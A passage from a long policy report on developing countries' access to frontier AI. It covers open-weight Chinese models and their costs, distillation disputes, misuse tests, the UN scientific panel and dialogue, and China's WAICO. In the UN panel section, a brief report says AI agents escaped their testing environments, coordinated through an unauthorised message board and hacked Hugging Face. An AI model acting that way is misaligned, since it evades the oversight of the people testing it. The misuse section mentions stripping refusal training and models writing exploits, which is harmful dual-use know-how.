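ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 either, according to an unnamed source in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Commission and ENISA are drafting a plan for European access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

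## Open-weight models: access that cannot be recalled

Most of the strongest models that a government can download and keep are Chinese. They first looked like a serious alternative to American services on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which worked through a problem in writing before answering. DeepSeek's licence let anyone run, alter or sell it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled OpenAI's closed model o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether good AI would need as many chips as they had assumed.

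Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they see a real change in the summer of 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that it ranked third in an independent comparison of general ability, behind two closed American models. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes as the largest open-weight model in the world.

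### What the weights provide

Besides control over its data, a ministry with its own copy gets a version that the developer cannot change or retire. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this advantage. It matters to an office that has spent a year checking how a model handles benefit claims and doesn't want to start again after an update.

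The ministry still has to get chips to run the models, which are getting larger. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 2,800 gigabytes of fast memory, more than a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has.

Access to the next version also depends on the developer's willingness to release its weights. Alibaba, which publishes many of its Qwen models, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service, according to Epoch AI. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for a time to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Developers may also run out of money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight laboratories will be the first to have trouble raising funds, and that the effects will appear in their models three to nine months later.

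Developers rarely publish the training data. Without it, a government cannot rebuild the model or find out which texts shaped its answers. A country also needs engineers to use the weights, so here too, how much it gains depends on its capacity to absorb the technology.

### Serving 300,000 civil servants

Suppose a mid-sized country with 300,000 civil servants wants to run an open-weight model with 750 billion parameters, about the size of Z.ai's recent GLM models. At one byte per parameter, one server with eight B300 chips can hold the model but cannot answer all the staff at once. The number of chips needed depends on how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the staff need in the busiest hour.

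| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Two thirds of the staff use the model on a working day | 200,000 people |
| Output | Each makes 20 requests, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer | 4 billion tokens a day |
| Peak | The busiest hour has 15 percent of the day's work | 167,000 tokens a second |
| Chips | A server writes 10,000 tokens a second; three servers are spare | 20 servers, 160 chips |
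| Electricity | 15 kilowatts per server, plus 40 percent for cooling | 420 kilowatts |
| Rent | $7.19 per chip per hour, all year | $10.1 million a year |
| Engineers | 30 people at $80,000 | $2.4 million a year |

The rent is a late-November market price for B300s reported by The Business Times, and would normally include electricity. The other inputs are rough assumptions. The assumed speed is cautious, since DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight older chips generated about 14,800 tokens a second with a model of similar size. A small installation would run less efficiently and would also spend time processing the documents staff send.

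The total rent is $12.5 million a year, or about $42 per civil servant. If a server costs $600,000, the government could instead buy all 20 for $12 million. They would use about as much electricity as 350 American homes, which would cost about $440,000 a year at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over four years, buying and powering the servers would cost about a third as much as renting them, though the country would also need a building with a reliable electricity supply and, in some cases, an American export licence. The 160 chips have about the computing power of 560 H100s, a third of what a single buyer could have imported each year under the diffusion rule's exemption for small orders.

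In this example, running the model independently on rented chips costs somewhat more than using DeepSeek's own service, because the government pays for the chips at night and at weekends too. If each request also contains 3,000 tokens of input, the same work over 250 working days would cost about $8.7 million through DeepSeek, at the V4 Pro prices listed by CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre. The estimate also depends heavily on how people work. If staff gave the model whole tasks and each person used ten times as many tokens, the country would need about 1,600 chips, which would cost about $100 million a year to rent.

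### How many months behind?

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well as a new open one, then counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind are open models?* does this for R1 and o1-preview, an early version of o1. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses another company's index. CAISI runs its own tests, some of them unpublished, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and in its study of V4 Pro. AISI measures only hacking ability.

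| Source and date of estimate | Open models | What the tests cover | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind are open models?* | R1, January 2025 | One score threshold | 4.3 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of the best | General ability | 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best since January | General ability | 4 |
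| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI matched it with one from eight months earlier. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a set of mathematics problems, against 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro on material close to the public tests, or closed models may cope better with unfamiliar work, as Interconnects argues. Either way, a ministry whose work is very different from the public tests should plan for the wider gap.

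Months also say little about how much worse a model is. CAISI treats models like pupils sitting an exam and gives each a capability score c and each task a difficulty d. On its points scale, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − c) / 400))

V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time (d = 800), GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap on some measures. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a ranking of text answers while costing 40 percent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That headline overstated K3's progress. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. These comparisons exclude models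 that laboratories have not released.

### Users and languages

Xinhua reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over a year from Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. Chinese officials count more than 10 billion downloads worldwide. Downloads are a sign of developers' interest but a poor measure of how much each country uses the models, since one company can download a model thousands of times and a ministry can serve a whole government from one copy. Chinese models have led for 29 weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. They process 119 trillion tokens a week there, or about 17 trillion a day, while People's Daily Online puts daily use inside China at more than 500 trillion.

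The best available evidence for Africa is Microsoft's January 2026 estimate that people there used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Much of this use is first-level access through DeepSeek's free chatbot app. There are no reliable counts of African governments or firms running their own copies of the models.

Singapore is a clearer example of what a state can do with published weights. In late 2025, its national AI programme released Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages. The programme had built earlier versions on American open-weight models and built this one on Alibaba's Qwen, changing suppliers while keeping its own language data and tests.

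Qwen supports 119 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and support does not guarantee quality. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of a November 2026 brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI, describes substantial performance gaps in many languages with little training data. In some of these languages, users can also get around a model's safety protections more easily. The panel recommends tests written with native speakers. A country that has the weights can also retrain the model if it can collect enough good text. Running the model may still cost more, because the same text often breaks into more tokens in Amharic or Burmese than in English.

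### Distillation and the American response

Some of the ability in Chinese open-weight models may come from closed American ones through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, discards the poor answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. Laboratories openly distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service. A company that offers its model only as a service can end up helping to build one that anyone can download.

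Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many could have looked like ordinary customers. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a letter to a congressional committee the same month, according to Defense One (2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in these accusations, and even proving them would not show how much of a model's ability came from such exchanges.

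On 22 April 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would create a public list of foreign companies responsible for distillation campaigns and authorise sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The next day the White House issued a memorandum that blamed entities "principally based in China" and promised to help American companies identify the campaigns, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the crackdown to American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. By mid-October the government had not blacklisted any company over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

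The companies acted sooner. Claude's written reasoning is especially useful for training another model, and editing the conversation around it is a common way to extract more. Anthropic now prevents such editing for all developers who use its newest models. It also bans suspicious accounts and charges for some malicious requests that return nothing useful. Zhou reports that the company estimates these measures cut the reasoning others could extract by 90 to 99 percent, with some disadvantage to legitimate customers.

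Better defences against distillation may be starting to slow Chinese developers. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because of these defences, according to one of The Business Times' unnamed sources. One late model is weak evidence, especially since the rule on remote use of chips took effect that month and may also have contributed to the delay. If distillation was important to Chinese developers' progress, the gap between open and closed models should widen during 2027.

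### Monopoly and independence

Supporters of open weights argue that closed models leave the benefits of AI with a few companies and countries. Chinese state news agency Xinhua makes this argument, though China has an interest in it because it promotes open models in its diplomacy. Chatham House also expects that a shift towards cheaper open-source models would help smaller countries' AI industries win customers. Price differences between open and closed models support the argument. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far.

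Critics answer that a country which leaves an American service for a Chinese model has only changed which supplier it depends on for new models. Supporters can point to Singapore's switch, and to new American open-weight models such as Reflection AI's Beam, released in October 2026. Published weights protect the work a government already does with AI, but a government that needs to keep up with the frontier depends on a few developers continuing to give away expensive models.

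### Misuse

Anyone can also download the model and use it to attack a hospital. AISI stresses that the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that people with the weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but did not refuse any of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits.

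Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Clem Delangue, the company's head, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

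These experiments show what attackers could do but are poor evidence of how often anyone does it. So far, open models have come out months after closed ones, which has given defenders some time to find and repair flaws with the better closed model first. This helps only those with access to the closed model, which many poorer countries lack. The danger would be far greater if an open model had a harmful ability that no repair could guard against, such as giving detailed help in making a biological weapon. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate.

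### Chinese influence

A model can carry political views to its users. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. Supporters of open weights reply that users can retrain the model, as the American company Perplexity did with R1 to remove Chinese censorship. A well-staffed ministry could do the same, but a school that installs the model probably will not. Without the training data, nobody can be sure of having found every bias.

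China cannot switch off a copy of an open-weight model in Nairobi or read what people type into it. It can still gain goodwill, and local programmers who learn on Qwen may prefer Chinese products later. Users of DeepSeek's app, by contrast, send their questions to the company.

Congress is considering restrictions that could affect which models other countries choose. Zhou describes a section of the Senate's defence bill that would bar the Pentagon from buying or using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from them. Singapore's Qwen-SEA-LION would probably count as a derived model. A government that builds on a Chinese model might therefore need a second system for joint work with American forces.

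## The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI

Since 2025, the United Nations has created a panel of 40 scientists who assess the evidence on AI and a regular meeting where governments discuss it. Neither can inspect a data centre or make a company share a model, and neither could have reversed the American order of June 2026. A government that lost access could have complained at the meeting, and the panel could have described the effects. The Security Council can give states binding orders, but the United States can veto them.

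### From the advisory body to resolution 79/325

Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 experts in October 2023. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body examined seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, such as G7 statements and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none of them, and that only the G7 countries had taken part in all seven. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) connects the figure of 118 to the UN's latest arguments over AI.

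The number depends partly on what the body chose to count, since Kenya could not have joined a G7 statement even if it had wanted to. But the body also objected to this exclusion, arguing that small groups of rich states were writing principles that companies and other governments would later treat as the normal way to run AI. Its proposals included a scientific panel, a dialogue among governments and a fund for poorer countries. It did not yet recommend an agency with powers of inspection.

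Governments took up the first two ideas that month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. They also asked Guterres to work out voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity in developing countries. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus, meaning that no government called for a vote.

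| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | All member states, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Who appoints | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them | The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs |
| What it produces | A yearly report and shorter briefs | A summary by the co-chairs |
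| Subject | Civilian AI | Civilian AI |
| How long it lasts | Three years | One more session, on 3–4 May 2027 |

The Assembly can only make recommendations to states on such matters, so it could not give the panel or the dialogue power to bind them. The last row of the table shows another weakness. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the dialogue as a yearly event, but participants in a discussion reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that governments have so far approved only one more session. The panel could therefore outlast the dialogue that is supposed to use its work.

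The consensus ended before the panel first met. When the Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, the United States called the panel an overreach and forced a vote, which it lost 117 to 2. Paraguay cast the other vote against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

The panel's members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, the most that the resolution allows, and eight members come from Africa. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The panel's report ends with a page on its donors, so at least part of its funding is voluntary.

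### Access and capacity

The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 defines the AI divide as more than a lack of access. A state also needs the skills and infrastructure to absorb AI, and a government able to regulate it and guide its development. The health ministry with an account at a foreign AI company has access, but if none of its staff can test whether the model summarises records correctly in the local language, the ministry cannot tell whether the service is helping or harming patients.

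According to the United Nations panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models. Government experts generally see only the results that developers choose to share, and a ministry in a small country would learn even less. The panel suggests national and regional AI safety institutes, and tests suited to local dangers, such as scams in East Africa that use local languages and mobile money.

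The panel also expects national security concerns to keep the most powerful models restricted. It believes that wider access to compute, regional development and better coverage of languages would make lagging countries less dependent and weaken the threat to withdraw compute. Free credits from an American cloud company would instead give Washington more leverage, because it could cut them off.

There is little evidence on the effects of access in the places where it matters most. The panel warns that studies of AI's economic impact concentrate on rich, English-speaking countries, large firms and formal jobs. To show that institutions matter, it compares a relative fall of roughly 15 percent in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI with effects near zero in Denmark. The comparison is loose because the American figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25. Neither result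 is much evidence of AI's effects in Malawi, where most people work outside formal employment.

In November the panel published a brief on capacity-building. Its main finding, as summarised by UNIN, a network for UN staff, is that there is more than one way to build AI capacity. A country need not build frontier models, since AI made for particular tasks has already brought documented benefits in health and farming. The brief gives examples of national training programmes, shared computing and language resources that countries built themselves. It also warns against judging a country's progress by the number of chips it owns or people it has trained.

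This is consistent with Jeffrey Ding's argument that states gain more from using a technology widely than from inventing it. It is also practical advice for a country that could never afford a large data centre. But it is less useful to a government worried about foreign leverage, because a good crop-disease model saves harvests without giving the country any influence over the companies that supply its other AI.

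### A panel that makes no recommendations

The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase the UN's climate science panel also uses. In July, Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Their caution is understandable, since one of the two leading AI powers had voted against the panel's appointment and a list of demands would have made the findings easier to dismiss.

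Governments approve the main summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line, which is slow but makes the conclusions hard for them to disown. The AI panel had full control of its text, so it could publish five months after its appointment, but no government has formally accepted its findings.

Bradley McNeil, a researcher at McMaster University in Canada, doubts that the panel can keep politics out. In McNeil (2026), *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, he argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk already requires a political view. He writes that the panel treats exclusion from the AI economy as the problem and so assumes that poor countries should adopt AI quickly. Since a few foreign companies supply most of it, fast adoption would strengthen the companies whose power the panel warns about. In the title of another essay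 in the same magazine, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues say that the report "does not establish its independence".

McNeil is right that the report comes close to giving advice. It lists responses to the AI divide, including cheaper access to models and joint doctoral programmes, and says that a global fund may help. He is less convincing on the alternative, because a government that delayed adoption until the market became less concentrated might wait many years while its hospitals went without useful tools. Open-weight models also allow some adoption without a lasting tie to one company, though they still require a supplier of chips.

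The refusal to make recommendations also has a disadvantage, because the report gives governments options without ranking them or estimating their costs. Britain has an AI institute with the staff to do that work, but many of the 118 countries do not, and those countries most need outside advice.

The panel can bring awkward facts to governments' attention. In September, as leaders gathered in New York, it described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Center on International Cooperation, New York University, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Diplomats without technical staff could use the panel's account instead of relying on the companies' own.

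### The Geneva dialogue

The dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, five days after Fable 5 returned to foreign users. Delegations came from 163 countries. Only 75 member states had taken part in any of the seven earlier initiatives, so at least 88 of the countries in Geneva had joined none of them. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to the CADE Project's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

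The organisers had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions on what the dialogue should discuss. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups, which included companies, academics and campaigners, put safety first.

The difference in ranking reflects who chose to write. Most of the world's governments represent developing countries, where a shortage of electricity, engineers or chips is a daily problem and losing control of a frontier model seems a distant one. Researchers and campaigners who write to the UN about AI are often the people who study its dangers. The ranking does not mean that governments think safety unimportant. Building capacity and improving safety also overlap, since training people to test models helps a country do both.

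They conflict when it comes to spreading the strongest models. A government that puts capacity first would want a model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos 5, so that its banks could repair their systems. Someone who puts safety first might want as few organisations as possible to have it. The co-chairs' summary leaves that conflict open. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas:

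- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in electricity and internet infrastructure, compute, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and especially children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring everyone together.

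Few governments would object to any of these. The co-chairs wrote the summary in their own names, so no delegation had to accept it. Guterres had asked for more when he opened the session, including guaranteed access for developing countries, a pledge on child safety, and renewable power for every AI data centre by 2030. Guaranteed access would have mattered most to countries that had just seen the United States withdraw two models, but it would have required a promise from American companies and their government.

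The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Commission sent a director-general, who called for independent science and warned against a race to the bottom. In a later discussion organised by Brookings, several participants described the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract and thought the next steps were unclear, partly because the UN was about to change leaders. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026.

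### Paying for access

The advisory body's proposed fund has become Guterres's main way of addressing unequal capacity. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he set a $3 billion target for a Global Fund on AI, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. In July the panel still described the fund as a proposal. Contributions would be voluntary, whereas the 1982 seabed rules required member states to finance the Enterprise's first mine.

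Three billion dollars is about 1 percent of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. Divided equally among the 118 countries, it would give each about $25 million. The servers for the 300,000 civil servants in the earlier example would take $12 million of that, leaving $13 million for engineers, electricity and training. This would be a serious start for a small country. It would not bring any country near the frontier, because even the whole fund, spent only on chips, would buy less than a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2.

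The form of the contributions matters as much as the amount. McNeil objects that a fund relying on compute, models and training donated by large technology firms could deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce. A cloud company that donates a year of computing gains a customer whose engineers have learned its tools, as Hirschman would have expected. Cash that a government can spend with any supplier avoids most of that problem. Donated computing is still better than none for a university that needs to test a model next month, and a fund could accept it on the condition that recipients can move their work to another provider.

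In July the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications, launched an AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 members. They include the presidents of several countries and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are offline. These companies have the skills and equipment to help, but they also sell the technology the commission wants to spread.

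Estimates of what poor countries could gain from AI vary widely. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports two of them. The World Bank has suggested that AI could let developing countries achieve a century of development in a decade if they fix their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that AI could add about 4 percent to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions. The IMF's figure is a much safer basis for a budget. It amounts to less than half a percentage point of extra growth a year, which is welcome but would not close the gap with rich countries.

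### The Security Council in September

Until 2025, the main disagreement about AI at the UN was over who should take part in the discussions. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert central control over AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records the speech, which he gave the day before the General Assembly formally opened the dialogue.

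In September 2026, leaders raised AI in 128 of 194 speeches to the General Assembly, up from five in 2022. On 23 September, France used its turn as president of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on the dangers of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the Council should be involved because AI spreads expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that people could weaponize.

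Bengio and three company heads spoke: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Bengio asked for a shared definition of AI incidents and a common way to report them. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify one another's claims, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

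*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Altman and Amodei also called for the world to prevent any single company or country from holding too much of AI's power. Their own companies would be among the first affected. But common standards might also benefit those companies, since a large laboratory can afford tests and paperwork that a new competitor in Nairobi or São Paulo could not.

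Kratsios told the Council that fears about control were no reason to pause AI or bind it with a new global structure. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In the same speech he offered to share the benefits of American AI with allies and partners. So the United States was willing to provide access but objected to other states having a say in the terms.

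The United States had made the same offer in June outside the UN, at a meeting of Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged governments to seek "innovation sovereignty", which means contributing to new technology instead of trying to own every part of the supply chain. He argued that they should treat AI as an opportunity and focus less on restricting it, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement along these lines. Helberg spoke on 25 June, when the US government was still keeping Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign users.

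The other permanent members also differed. France wanted governments to write rules together within the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, planned to seek a single set of global standards through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation that gives development and security equal weight. Xinhua reported in Chinese that Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and any dialogue to be limited to governments and based on consensus.

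A binding decision by the Council would face a Russian veto as well as an American one, because Russia also rejects international control over what happens inside its borders, though it wants governments to use the UN for talks. The great powers can also deal with each other directly. The Center on International Cooperation notes a narrow agreement on AI incidents between the United States and China, in which the other 191 UN members had no say.

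China presents itself as the defender of a larger UN role. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. In October, China published the "Xiong'an Vision", a plan that calls for UN-centred regulation and more cooperation on open-source AI for developing countries. It is also building its own organisation in Shanghai. China has much to gain from this position, because it wins goodwill in the Global South while its rival rejects a larger UN role, and a consensus-based UN process is unlikely to constrain Chinese laboratories soon.

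Developing countries want to help write the rules as well as have access to the technology. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Council that these countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". Her country has a strong claim to be heard, since it mines most of the world's cobalt and has experienced the effects of being a poor state that supplies raw materials for an industry based elsewhere. Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, who chaired the General Assembly's debate, asked who designs AI, who benefits from it, who bears its risks and who is responsible for the harm it causes.

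### The November vote

Two months later Russia asked the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every member state, to approve a resolution on AI governance. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development, and supported the scientific panel and the dialogue. Kommersant reported that one of its 13 points would have states protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

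The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release. Russian reports give 42 abstentions. Abstentions don't count towards the result, so the draft passed with the support of only about two fifths of the UN's members.

| Government | Vote | Explanation |
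|---|---|---|
| Russia | For | The draft creates no duplicate processes |
| Mexico | For | But states must respect the mandates the Assembly has already given the panel and dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | Nobody has secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue |
| United States | Against | The draft favours particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union | Against | The draft departs from an earlier commitment and tries to steer a separate UN process on digital policy |
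| United Kingdom | Against | The text has no consensus |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural objections |

The American objection concerns a principle diplomats call technological neutrality. A resolution that promoted open-source AI over closed models, for example, would violate it. The EU complained about the timing. Governments will review the Global Digital Compact in 2027, and the EU probably meant that Russia was trying to settle part of that review before discussions began. Mexico had a similar concern about existing mandates but still voted yes.

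Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gave a different account. He said Western countries were using pretexts to delay decisions, most clearly in the discussions on sharing technology and helping poorer countries, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Vesti, the news site of Russian state television, presented the draft as a stand against a monopoly on AI by a few states or companies. Cuba argued more directly for developing countries, saying they needed a meaningful role in creating and using AI and in setting its rules.

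Chumakov may be partly right, because richer countries have resisted firm promises on technology in UN negotiations since the 1970s. But many of the governments that opposed his draft have supported UN work on AI. In February, most American allies voted for the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The November vote differed mainly in the sponsor and the text. The explanations of vote suggest that most of the 57 had a narrower disagreement than the deep split Mills sees over who has the authority to make rules for AI, and that only the United States opposed global governance in general.

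Zambia's abstention raised a more practical problem. A country can have a vote in the General Assembly but lack the money to send experts to a two-day meeting in New York, or to pay anyone to read the panel's report beforehand. Travel grants and a few trained officials might help such a country more by May 2027 than another resolution would.

The full Assembly will consider Russia's draft in December and will probably pass it, since the same states vote there, but it will not be binding. The governments that voted against it include the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies control several of the steps needed to make advanced chips. Developing countries had a far larger majority for the seabed convention in 1982, but that did not compel American mining companies to sell to them.

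## The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has set up an organisation outside the UN to offer developing countries training and technology. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Twenty-nine governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the UN's Geneva dialogue ended, but the United States is not a member.

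### The founding agreement

Li announced the idea with a thirteen-point plan for developing and governing AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government. A year later the emphasis had moved to training and practical projects.

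The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also set up working groups and admit other states and international bodies as observers. These details come from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the organisation's three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

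A summary by the state broadcaster CCTV (2026) mentions decision-making procedures but not how members vote or who pays. In August, Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak think tank CEIAS, wrote in its *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little was known about the funding. Funding matters because China's economy is larger than all the other members' combined. Even if each state has one vote, a government that pays most of the bills and supplies most of the technology will have a lot of influence over what the organisation does.

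UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His support gave WAICO some legitimacy but no formal place in the UN. CCTV reports that members will explore cooperation with the UN and help carry out the Global Digital Compact.

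Governments also have to approve the agreement at home. China's legislature was the first to do so, on 6 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). By then the organisation had 38 founding members and was still preparing to become fully operational.

### Members and absentees

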